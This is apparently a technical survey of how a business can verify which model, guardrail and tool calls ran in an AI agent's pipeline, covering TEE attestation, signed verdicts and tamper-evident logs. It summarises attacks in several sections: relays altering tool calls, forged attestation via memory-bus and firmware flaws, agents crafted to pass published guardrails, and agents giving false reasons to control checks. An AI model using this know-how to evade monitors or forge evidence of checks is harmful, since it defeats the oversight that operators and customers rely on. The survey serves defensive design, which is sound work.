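| Debug mode is off | The operator reads or changes the supposedly protected memory |
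| The measurement matches the expected value | The host runs different software |
| The nonce matches | The host replays a report from before it changed the software |
| The report contains the hash of this connection's key | The host shows one machine's report and connects the shop to another machine |
| The graphics processor has its own valid report and belongs to this machine | The model runs on unprotected hardware |
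| The hash of the weights matches the reference record | The right software loads the wrong model |

The attestation report describes the machine at one moment, so if the server restarts and presents a new key, the verifier has to run the checks again.

The shop also needs to know what measurement to expect. If the server's source code is public and always builds into an identical file, the shop or an auditor can build it and calculate the measurement. If the code is secret, customers get only a hash from the developer. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that a match then confirms only that "something with this digest is running". A secret server program could send every tenth request to a cheaper model and still pass the measurement check.

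### Adding the weights

The launch measurement usually leaves out the weights, because the server loads them from disk after it starts. The server therefore has to hash the weights itself and add the result to the attestation report. The customer can trust that hash after verifying the code that calculated it.

Some processors have a special register for values that arrive after launch. Software can add an entry but cannot erase one, because each new value of the register depends on the previous one:

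new value = H(old value, entry)

The server can reach the expected final value only by adding the expected entries in the expected order. The same method can cover the chat template and the sampling settings.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the hash for every answer. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, this would avoid reading 511 gigabytes again for each request. The TEE then signs each answer together with the details of how the model produced it. In simplified form,

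signature = Sign(nonce, hash of weights, input, system prompt, answer)

An attested connection protects an answer only on its way to the shop, but the shop can keep a signature on the answer. If a customer later disputes a refund, the shop can use the signature to show which weights and system prompt produced the decision.

This closes a gap in ordinary file signing, where someone can change the weights in memory after the host has checked the files. The TEE is supposed to block such changes from outside, and an auditor can read the server's code to confirm that it does not convert or replace the weights itself. If Prime Intellect had served DeepSeek V4.1 Flash this way, the intruder's modified weights would have produced the wrong hash, and a customer's verifier would not have sent the first request.

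A hash of secret weights identifies a closed model but doesn't show how it behaves. Imamura proposes testing the weights in a second TEE, which would sign the test scores together with the hash. The customer would compare that hash with the one in the server's report. For example, a developer could prove how often its secret model resists malicious instructions without giving the weights to an auditor. However, the developer could run many tests and publish only the good scores, so customers should specify the test they want. Imamura has built only a small prototype, which checks Python code for security flaws.

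### Confidential GPUs

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which a TEE in the main processor does not cover. NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a Blackwell GPU in this mode encrypts its link to the main processor and, in machines with several GPUs, the links between them. The GPU produces its own attestation report and releases the keys for these links only after its attestation succeeds.

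On Hopper, a customer who needs several GPUs must take all the GPUs in the machine. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Blackwell B300 machines can instead give different customers confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs on a shared network. The host still runs that network's control software. Customers can verify the main processor's report and the GPU's mode, but they see the network's state only from inside their own virtual machine.

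Song notes that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic runs Claude partly on those chips, so NVIDIA's attestation could cover only some of Anthropic's servers.

Businesses can already buy the basic parts. Google Cloud rents out confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, and Meta uses TEEs for WhatsApp's Private Processing. Xie and colleagues list gateways from OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala Network that attest their own software, but report that clients can verify that software only after sending their prompt. Cai and colleagues consider adoption by providers the main obstacle, since a customer cannot attest a machine unless its host offers attestation.

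### The cost of confidential mode

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found that an H100 lost 4% to 8% of its throughput (tokens produced per second). *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on the same kind of chip. It reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, as percentages of throughput in confidential mode. The table gives these losses as percentages of normal throughput, so its figures are smaller.

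| Hardware and model | Conditions | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, Llama 3 8B | One request at a time | 15.4% | Cai and colleagues |
| One H100, Llama 3 8B | 64 requests at once | 2.9% | Cai and colleagues |
| One H100, Mistral 7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Tuned software | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
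| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Tuned software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Standard software, untuned | 35% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, traced most of the avoidable slowdown to communication between the main processor and the GPU. Each command sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, while the GPU's calculations were no slower. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode. Bundling the commands into one reduced the ratio to 1.04.

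A busy server handles many requests with each command, which helps explain why the loss in Cai and colleagues' test fell so much at 64 requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200. A host that serves few customers at once, or uses standard software, should expect a larger loss.

Users also wait longer for the first token, by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen in the Mozilla team's tests (Wang, Waqas and Smith). The team suggests that hosts with similar machines initially plan for 15% to 25% extra capacity. Even the highest overheads are small compared with those of cryptographic proofs.

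### Signing the answer at the provider

An attested connection protects an answer only as far as its endpoint. If the shop buys through an ordinary relay, the connection ends at the relay, which could still change a £40 refund to £49.

Agents are poor at noticing such changes. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with 400 malicious changes made at a relay. Without extra protection, none of the agents blocked any of them. Lists of permitted commands and reviews by another model helped in some settings but did not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues tried filters that look for suspicious content, and the best one caught only 30% of altered programming answers at a 5% false-alarm rate.

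Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the part of the answer that the agent will execute. Their system, sign-c, has a signing program at the provider and a checking program beside the agent. For each answer, the provider's program signs

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

where s identifies the conversation, t is the turn, q is the request and c is the tool call. The function κ puts a message into a standard form, so that harmless changes by a relay, such as different spacing or a different order of fields, do not affect the hash. A change from £40 to £49 does affect it, and the shop's program then refuses to run the refund. Including s and t prevents a relay from reusing a genuine refund instruction from an earlier conversation.

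A relay could also remove the signature, making it look as if the provider never signs its answers. The shop's program therefore has to know in advance that this provider signs, and which public key it uses. The program can get both facts directly from the provider's website or as part of its own installation, but not through the relay.

The researchers tested sign-c on new-api, a popular relay program, with their own signing program standing in for a provider's. In this test, sign-c rejected all 411 altered coding answers and accepted all 694 genuine answers. The true error rate on genuine answers could still be as high as about 0.4%. The researchers did not test answers that a relay had reassembled from a stream or translated between two providers' formats. The median delay was 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the time the model took to answer.

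The signature does not cover the model's name or the text for the customer, so a relay could still change "Your refund is approved" to "Your refund is denied". An optional layer encrypts the whole message between the two programs, which should prevent such changes.

A signature also cannot show whether the provider has substituted a model because, as Song puts it, the signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The signature is stronger evidence if the signing key exists only inside an attested TEE that also runs the model.

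### Sealing the relay in a TEE

Xie and colleagues put the relay in a TEE, which requires nothing from the provider. Their system, AEGIS, runs an 851-line program inside an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE. The program decrypts each message and passes it on unchanged. Billing and account management stay on the operator's ordinary machine, which receives only encrypted messages and usage figures such as token counts. The list of permitted destinations is part of the measured code, so the operator cannot send messages anywhere else.

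A small program on the customer's side checks the attestation before it sends the message. Because the measured code is short, customers can review it themselves or have a coding agent review it. In a trial with ten planted faults, OpenAI's Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean version.

The researchers tried four kinds of attack on an ordinary relay and on AEGIS:

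- changing a tool call
- replacing a software package with a malicious one
- making changes only under chosen conditions
- searching messages for passwords and keys

All four succeeded on the ordinary relay and failed on AEGIS. In another test, the operator's machine specified a different model from the one the customer requested, and AEGIS still forwarded the customer's choice. The operator therefore cannot switch to a cheaper model by editing the request.

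AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request. The same program outside a TEE added 3.7 milliseconds, so the TEE accounted for 2.0. The delay grew with request size, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes.

| | sign-c | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to adopt it | Provider and customer | Relay operator and customer |
| What the relay's operator can still change unnoticed | Text for the customer, unless the optional encryption is on | Nothing in the message |
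| What the operator can still read | Everything, or only routing details with the optional encryption | Message lengths, timing and usage figures |
| Evidence the customer can keep | A signature on each tool call | None |
| Median added time | 2.97 ms | 5.7 ms, including ordinary relaying |

AEGIS suits a customer whose provider will not sign answers, and sign-c suits one whose relay will not use a TEE. Each has weaknesses not shown in the table. Nitro Enclaves depend on Amazon's virtualisation software, so AEGIS customers must also trust Amazon. An operator who records message sizes and timing may be able to reconstruct some of the text of a streamed answer.

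### Calls to outside models and services

AEGIS attests the relay but not the model that answers. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, and their measured code treats the provider as an ordinary website with a valid certificate. One of the three services they tested was OpenRouter, which is itself a relay that passes requests to other hosts. A customer could fully verify AEGIS and still get an answer from a low-precision copy of the model at one of those hosts.

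The same limit applies to any attested program that calls an outside service. Attestation can show that the program sends the request to a certain address and returns the reply unchanged, but not what produced the reply. For example, if an attested agent looks up an order in an ordinary database, the database's operator can still change the order's price. A filter that runs as an outside service has the same problem, so it needs its own evidence.

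Software loaded after launch can cause a similar problem. Imamura notes that a shared library on the server can change without affecting the application's own hash. An auditor should therefore list everything the measured code loads or calls and ask for evidence about each item.

Attesting every machine on the route would let the shop verify which model ran. The shop would verify the relay, and the relay would forward requests only to a host whose attestation included the right measurement and hash of the weights. Xie and colleagues describe this extension but have not built it. If the last machine belongs to a closed-model developer that offers no attestation, the shop still has to trust the developer about which model ran.

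### Attacks on TEEs

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the protections that attestation depends on. Some of the attacks require physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) observed traffic between processor and memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign reports for software running outside a TEE. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own while running a chatbot interface without any protection. A dishonest host could use the same weakness to attest one model and run another.

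The underlying problem is that current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing this requires changing the processor's hardware. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited a different weakness. Their device stopped a server from updating parts of its memory, so a protected machine kept using old data without detecting it. On Intel TDX, they could also forge attestation reports.

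The chipmakers do not promise protection against this kind of access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeats that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

Other attacks need only control of the host's software, and most of the recent ones affect AMD. Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Mior* (2026) does the same in another way. The German research centre CISPA described StackWarp, which can take over a protected virtual machine on five generations of AMD processors if hyperthreading, a common performance feature, is on. *SKYFALL* leaks data from protected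 machines, and AMD has listed the flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities. AMD said of a further attack, PowerHooK, that the researchers had found another way to exploit known weaknesses.

Chipmakers can fix some software flaws with new firmware and revoke the old version. Verifiers that check firmware versions will then reject machines that have not updated. This does not help once an attacker has the secret from which a machine's attestation keys are derived, because the attacker could use it to make an insecure machine appear up to date. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone.

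Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can also defeat the connection check in the verifier's list by diverting the connection to a compromised machine after the customer has verified a genuine one (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

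How much these attacks matter depends on whom the customer suspects. An attestation from a machine the host owns is weaker evidence than one from a machine it rents in a large cloud company's guarded data centre, because the host has physical access to its own machines and may have a motive to cheat. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check a machine's location or accept only listed processors. A remote intruder cannot attach a device to the memory, but one who gains control of the host's system software could still use an attack such as Mior on a vulnerable server.

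## Proving that a guardrail ran

An attested model server can show a customer which model answered, but a guardrail is often a separate program, and the answer may never have passed through it. Test inputs and verdict counts show whether a filter is generally active, but a customer who wants evidence about a particular answer needs a proof delivered with that answer.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can prove that a guardrail ran by running it and signing a statement about each answer. Alternatively, the guardrail can sign its own verdict, and the next stage of the pipeline can require that signed verdict before acting.

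### A public guardrail around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who claims that an agent uses a certain open-source guardrail. The developer won't show anyone the agent's prompts because they are trade secrets, so users have to take the claim on trust.

Their solution is a wrapper, a public program that contains the guardrail and its settings. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through it. The proof has five steps:

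1. The TEE loads the wrapper and measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
3. A user sends a request x, and the agent produces an answer r under the guardrail's control.
4. The TEE signs the wrapper's measurement m together with a hash of the request and answer, H(x, r).
5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code, hashes their own copies of x and r, and compares both with the signed document.

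m changes if the developer removes the guardrail or weakens its settings. If the developer sends an unfiltered answer with the document from a filtered answer, the hash of the unfiltered answer does not match the document.

The researchers built their prototype for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and an AWS Nitro Enclave as the TEE. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the answer in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should with any sound hash and signature. These trials test whether the prototype works correctly, but not whether it can withstand a skilled attacker.

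The delay measurements covered two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | Ordinary machine | Inside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Generating an answer, Llama Guard test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
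| Generating an answer, Loki test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Creating the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory, so it needs a larger machine. That machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 an hour for one that could run the agent without a TEE. The difference is about $131 over a 30-day month, which matters more to a hobbyist running a chatbot than to a shop handling thousands of refunds.

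### What a valid proof leaves open

A guardrail can run as declared and still make the wrong decision. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe items, and 13% of the items it classified as safe were unsafe. An answer it wrongly passed would still come with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. The researchers therefore warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

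Publishing the guardrail also helps a malicious developer, who can study it and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that have performed well in public testing.

The private agent also poses a risk because it runs in the same enclave as the wrapper. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run its own commands, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement taken at launch. The researchers suggest letting developers add only prompts and other material that cannot run as code. This would not suit developers who need to run secret code.

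The prototype's proof also does not cover Llama Guard, the model that gave the verdict, because it ran outside the enclave and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such outside services.

In the Telegram chat version, the signed document covered only the answer. A developer could therefore reuse a genuine proof for "Yes, that is safe" with the same answer to a different question. Users should require a hash that covers both the request and the answer, and treat an answer without a proof as unchecked.

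### A verdict that the payment service requires

The shop needs to stop any refund that has not passed the shop's own refund check, which is a different problem from the one facing a user of a stranger's agent.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against written rules and signs the decision to allow or deny it. If the checking service is unavailable, the call fails by default. The check added a median delay of 53 milliseconds. In a public contest with a $5,000 prize, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under permissive rules. Under restrictive rules, none of 879 attempts succeeded, although the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

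This design relies on the agent's software to request the check, so the tool can still run if the software skips that step. The shop can prevent this by making the payment service require a signed verdict.

Suppose the agent proposes refunding £40 on order 4417. The refund check confirms that the amount is within the £50 limit and signs a verdict. The payment service receives the verdict with the instruction, verifies the signature, and compares each field with the refund it is about to make:

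| Field in the verdict | Value | Misuse that the payment service can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and session | Customer-service agent, session 8812 | Another agent presents the verdict |
| Action | Refund | Someone uses it to authorise a bank transfer |
| Hash of the arguments | Order 4417, £40, original card | The amount becomes £49, or the money goes to another card |
| Policy | Hash of refund check 1.8 and its settings | An older check with a higher limit approved the refund |
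| Expiry | Two minutes after signing | Someone saves the verdict for later |
| Permitted uses | One | The agent requests the same refund twice |

A provider's signature on a tool call would show only that a relay had not altered the call, while this verdict also shows that the refund check approved it.

Several proposals use similar fields. The token in *Approval Laundering* (2026) covers the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry, and stays on the server so the agent never holds it. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) recommends adding the recipient and purpose, a recommendation based on observed agent behaviour rather than tests of defences. The signed receipt in *CATP* (2026) includes the policy's hash at the time of the decision, so a later edit to the policy cannot change what the receipt refers to.

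A signature cannot show whether someone has since cancelled or used the verdict. *AGENTCAP* (2026) therefore has its gateway look up cancellations and remaining uses before each action.

### Making sure the refund happens once

Single-use verdicts alone do not prevent double payments. Suppose the payment service refunds the £40 but its confirmation gets lost. The agent receives no confirmation, so it requests the refund again. The refund check approves the request and signs a new verdict, and the customer receives £80 even though each verdict was used only once.

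*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents repeat requests in this way. It ran three model families through 10,152 simulated tasks in which the outcome of an action was uncertain. The agents made an equivalent second request in 39.8% of cases, and in 58% of cases where a confirmation had gone missing.

Their remedy is a permanent record of the approval itself, which every verdict for that refund must refer to. The record moves through three states:

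issued → prepared → committed

Just before payment, the record changes to "prepared" and receives a fixed key. Only one process can make this change, so two copies of the agent cannot both proceed. The payment service stores the key with the result. If the agent tries again, the service finds the stored key and returns the earlier result without paying again. The record becomes "committed" once the service confirms the payment.

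This worked in 12,000 tests that stopped and restarted the software at different points, with an average delay of 0.92 milliseconds. It requires the payment service to honour the key. When the researchers used a service that did not, duplicate payments were again possible.

The software also has to recognise that "£40" and "40.00 GBP" mean the same amount. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests that passed as new ones from 13.9% to 0.9%.

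However, correct records cannot make up for incorrect labels. When Xu and colleagues marked actions with side effects as read-only, 97% of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

### Two systems that control execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, extend the idea from one action to a whole task. Each task begins with a contract that fixes who is acting, what they may do and for how long. A gateway signs a decision on each proposed action. A separate component, the effector, carries out approved actions and is the only one with the credentials to do so. A recorder signs and links the records. A validator then accepts the task only if:

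- the task began with a signed approval under a contract in force
- each action with an effect has an earlier signed approval that covers it
- nothing that followed from a refusal had any effect
- the records are unaltered and in order
- the recorded inputs and settings match those saved for replaying the task

The effector must get a signed receipt from the recorder before it changes anything, so every payment leaves a record if only the effector can make payments. Anyone else who obtained the effector's credentials could make a payment outside the system, and the validator could accept a record that omits that payment.

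Rhodes and Kang, who work for AlphaBitCore, built a prototype on one machine. Its validator rejected every record in 10,000 trials with actions that bypassed the gateway and 10,000 with altered histories, and it accepted every unmodified record. They note that these results confirm the mechanism works as designed, not that it is secure. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 66% of the normal time for a very short task but only 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel tasks.

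*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) controls execution with temporary credentials instead of signed verdicts. The model has no access to the systems it manages. It proposes an action and gives a reason, such as shutting down a server because its memory is full. It sees placeholder names instead of the servers' real ones.

The control software first checks the proposal against written policy and the actual state of the system. It then checks whether the model's reason for the action fits the facts. If the model proposes shutting down a server because of high processor use, but processor use is only 15%, the proposal fails. In the shop, a similar check could reject a refund for a kettle reported as broken on arrival if the courier still has it. The software gives an approved action a credential that covers only that action and expires when the action finishes.

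He and Yu tested their prototype, OpenKedge, on 10,000 simulated requests to manage cloud servers. Policy rules blocked 2,325 of the 2,500 unsafe requests, and the check on reasons blocked the other 175. All 7,500 harmless requests went through, and replaying the records reproduced each action. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds.

The perfect score applies only to this set of simulated requests, which the researchers assembled themselves. An agent could still pass the second check if its false reason happened to match the system's readings.

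### Attesting the component that gives the verdict

A signed verdict is good evidence for the shop if the shop runs the check. If the host runs it, a dishonest host could sign "approved" without checking anything. Rhodes and Kang likewise assume in their security argument that nobody has compromised the gateway's and recorder's signing keys.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system for regulators who want to observe an agent before its release. The component that issues verdicts runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls. A monitor compares each actual call with the list, blocks any that differ, and records its verdict. One hardware attestation covers the whole record, so several regulators can check it independently.

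In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every unexpected tool call and allowed every expected one. Building and attesting the record took less than 1% of the normal running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE.

The monitor also uses a language model to check whether disclosures of personal data comply with privacy law. This check was less reliable. It blocked 81.8% to 100% of unlawful disclosures and allowed 90% to 96% of lawful ones, depending on which model ran the agent.

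Proof that a guardrail ran correctly shows more when the guardrail enforces an exact rule. If the rule is a refund limit, the proof is also strong evidence that the refund was within the limit. Whether content is unsafe is a matter of judgement, so proving that a classifier examined an answer does not change the classifier's error rate. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "proof" in another sense. A solver determines whether a proposed action satisfies formal rules before the action runs, which took an average of 0.44 milliseconds in the paper's test on financial transfers. The operator gets a definite answer under those rules, but an outsider would still need evidence that the solver ran.

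*KNOX* also shows that a monitor can miss a tool's actions, because it detects the original tool call but not the requests the tool may make directly to the operating system while it runs. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden requests, and restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. The hardware attestation does not directly confirm that those restrictions were in place. Duddu and colleagues leave this check for future work.

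### Proving that the model passed an audit

Some customers need evidence about the model's general behaviour. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) links each answer to an earlier evaluation of the model.

As in Imamura's proposal, a TEE tests the model and attests the score together with a hash of the weights. Here an auditor supplies the tests, which stay hidden from the developer, and the TEE also publishes a hash of the tests. The TEE that serves customers loads a model only if the model's hash matches the audited one. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

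The audit result describes the model's average behaviour on a set of tests. It does not show that a separate filter examined any particular answer, and a model with a good score can still give a harmful answer.

The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B in a Nitro Enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a 16-bit copy on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their detailed prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches their price for running the model on a CPU without an enclave. They expect a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

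For models too large for the trusted execution environment (TEE), one proposal is to audit a low-precision copy and deploy the full version. The TEE can attest that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike. On the MMLU benchmark, the 4-bit copy in the enclave scored 51.4% and the 16-bit copy on the GPU scored 58.9%, although their context sizes also differed. A customer who needs assurance about the full model should ask for an audit of that model.

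### Where each kind of evidence fits

An attested wrapper helps people who rely on an agent run by someone they have little reason to trust. They can check that the guardrail ran on a particular answer without seeing the developer's prompts. The wrapper is most useful when the guardrail is public, its error rate is known, and any model it calls also runs in a TEE.

A required verdict is useful for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, because it stops an unchecked action before it happens. If the shop runs both the refund check and the payment service, it can do this with ordinary signatures, without a TEE. It should still give the payment credentials only to the payment service, since any other program with a copy could issue refunds without a verdict.

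An attestable audit suits a hospital or bank that approved one version of a model and needs to know it is still getting that version. Every update changes the hash and requires another audit, so a developer who releases new weights every month may prefer to attest a guardrail that stays the same across releases.

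## Keeping logs that reveal tampering

Customers often dispute the agent's refund decisions weeks later, so the shop needs a record of how its pipeline handled each request. The administrator of a tamper-evident log can still edit it, but other people can detect later changes and deletions.

### What one entry needs

An entry should hold enough to reconstruct a request and compare it with the reference record in force at the time. Here is a possible entry for the kettle refund, with invented hashes:

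| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 3; 3 December 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | Identifies the reference record in force |
| Request and session | 70216; 8812 | Matches the entry to other parties' records |
| Route | Shop application, relay, host's endpoint | Reveals an undeclared relay or fallback |
| Model | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017; weights 3fa9…, from the host's attestation | Reveals model substitution |
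| Configuration | Serving software 9e42…; system prompt 52bd…; tool list c716…; temperature 1.0 | Reveals changed settings |
| Guardrails | Input filter 2.3, output filter 2.3 and refund check 1.8: all "allow" | Reveals a skipped check or an old version |
| Tool call proposed | Refund £40, order 4417, original card | Shows what the model asked for |
| Tool call executed | Refund £40, order 4417, original card | Shows what the payment service did |
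| Input and output | Hashes 6b1d… and e07a… | Confirms a saved copy of the conversation |
| Previous entry | Hash a94c… | Links the entries |

The entry must also state where each value came from. If the host returns only a model name, the shop should log that name as the host's claim. Copying the expected hash from the reference record would make the entry match the record no matter which model answered.

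*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for agents that records similar fields, as well as any human approval, the documents the model had read, and which agent delegated the task. The system leaves out the model's written reasoning, which varies between model versions and may be confidential.

Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that AIMS, a draft standard for agent identity, requires logs to include the action an agent requested but does not require the action's arguments. An entry that recorded only "refund" would not show whether the amount was £40 or £49.

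### Linking the entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entry i)

If an administrator changes £40 to £49 in entry 3, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. As with signed tool calls, the software has to put each entry into a standard form before hashing it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only changes to the final entry, because no later entry stores its hash.

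An administrator who controls the whole log can edit an entry and hide the change by recalculating every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that chains agents' authorisation decisions, warns that only a comparison with a hash stored elsewhere can detect such a rewrite. The operator should therefore regularly send the latest 32-byte hash to someone outside its control.

### Checking one entry in a large log

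To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, an auditor has to process every entry after it. A Merkle tree, the structure that proof systems use to commit to a model's weights, makes this much quicker. Here is the tree for a log with four entries:

```
              root
            /      \
         h12        h34
        /   \      /   \
      h1    h2   h3    h4
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the four entries, h1 to h4. Above them, h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4), and the root is H(h12, h34). The operator signs the root and gives it to the auditor.

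To prove that the kettle refund is in the log, the operator sends entry 3 together with h4 and h12. The auditor hashes the entry to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to compute a root. If this matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. The auditor does not need to see any other customer's entry.

This is called an inclusion proof, and it grows by only one hash each time the log doubles. For a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, a standard hash function.

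A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing the old ones. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h12, when the log had two entries. After two more entries, the operator sends h34, and the auditor checks that H(h12, h34) equals the new root. If the operator had changed entry 1 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different hash in place of h12, and the operator could not feasibly find an h34 that would make the check pass.

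These protections add little time or storage. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an event in their full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 entries would fill about 51 megabytes.

### Witnesses

A dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log, showing the shop the one with the refund and the auditor the one without it. Each version passes every inclusion and consistency check. The shop and the auditor can discover the difference only by comparing roots.

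An outside witness can make that comparison for them. The witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. If the shop and the auditor accept only roots with the witness's signature, the operator cannot get both versions accepted unless the witness cooperates. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) suggests registering records with several independent logs, so that nobody has to rely on just one.

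Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their Merkle roots on a blockchain instead. When they created ten conflicting versions of a log, the hash chain and Merkle tree detected none of them, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the versions with the published roots detected all ten.

Publishing one root per 100 entries would cost an estimated $2.30 for 100,000 entries on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. An intruder could still rewrite entries made since the last published root, or up to 100 seconds of activity if the system logs one entry a second.

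A blockchain is most useful to organisations that have not agreed on an intermediary. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. They suggest that a shared public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper than a blockchain when the parties have agreed on an auditor, though they did not test either. A second copy inside the operator's own systems is a poor substitute because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, users of such a log still have to trust the operator.

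### Certificate Transparency and the drafts for agents

Certificate Transparency, which protects encrypted connections to websites, is the established model for such logs. A certificate is an issuer's statement that a particular key belongs to a particular website, such as a bank's. A careless or hacked issuer could certify an impostor's key. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public Merkle-tree logs, which the bank can monitor for certificates it never requested. Major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging.

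*Right to History* (2026) introduces PunkGo, a system that applies the same design to the actions of AI agents. The analogy is imperfect because agents' logs are mostly private, so the public cannot monitor them. An agent's action can also take effect without a log entry unless some component blocks unlogged actions. Rhodes and Kang describe an effector that makes a payment only after it receives a signed receipt from the recorder, which has the same effect as the browser's refusal.

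Several proposals for a common log format have been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines log entries linked by a hash chain, with optional signatures. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user, the agent and the outside service each keep records with a shared identifier. If an agent books an expensive business-class ticket instead of the cheap one its user asked for, those records could show whether the error came from the user's agent, the booking agency's or the airline's. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for an IETF meeting on the subject, includes a draft charter for discussion. All of this work is still in progress, and none of it is a standard yet.

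### Missing and false entries

A protected log shows that nobody has changed its entries since an outside party received a root that covers them. It does not show that the operator recorded every event, or that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

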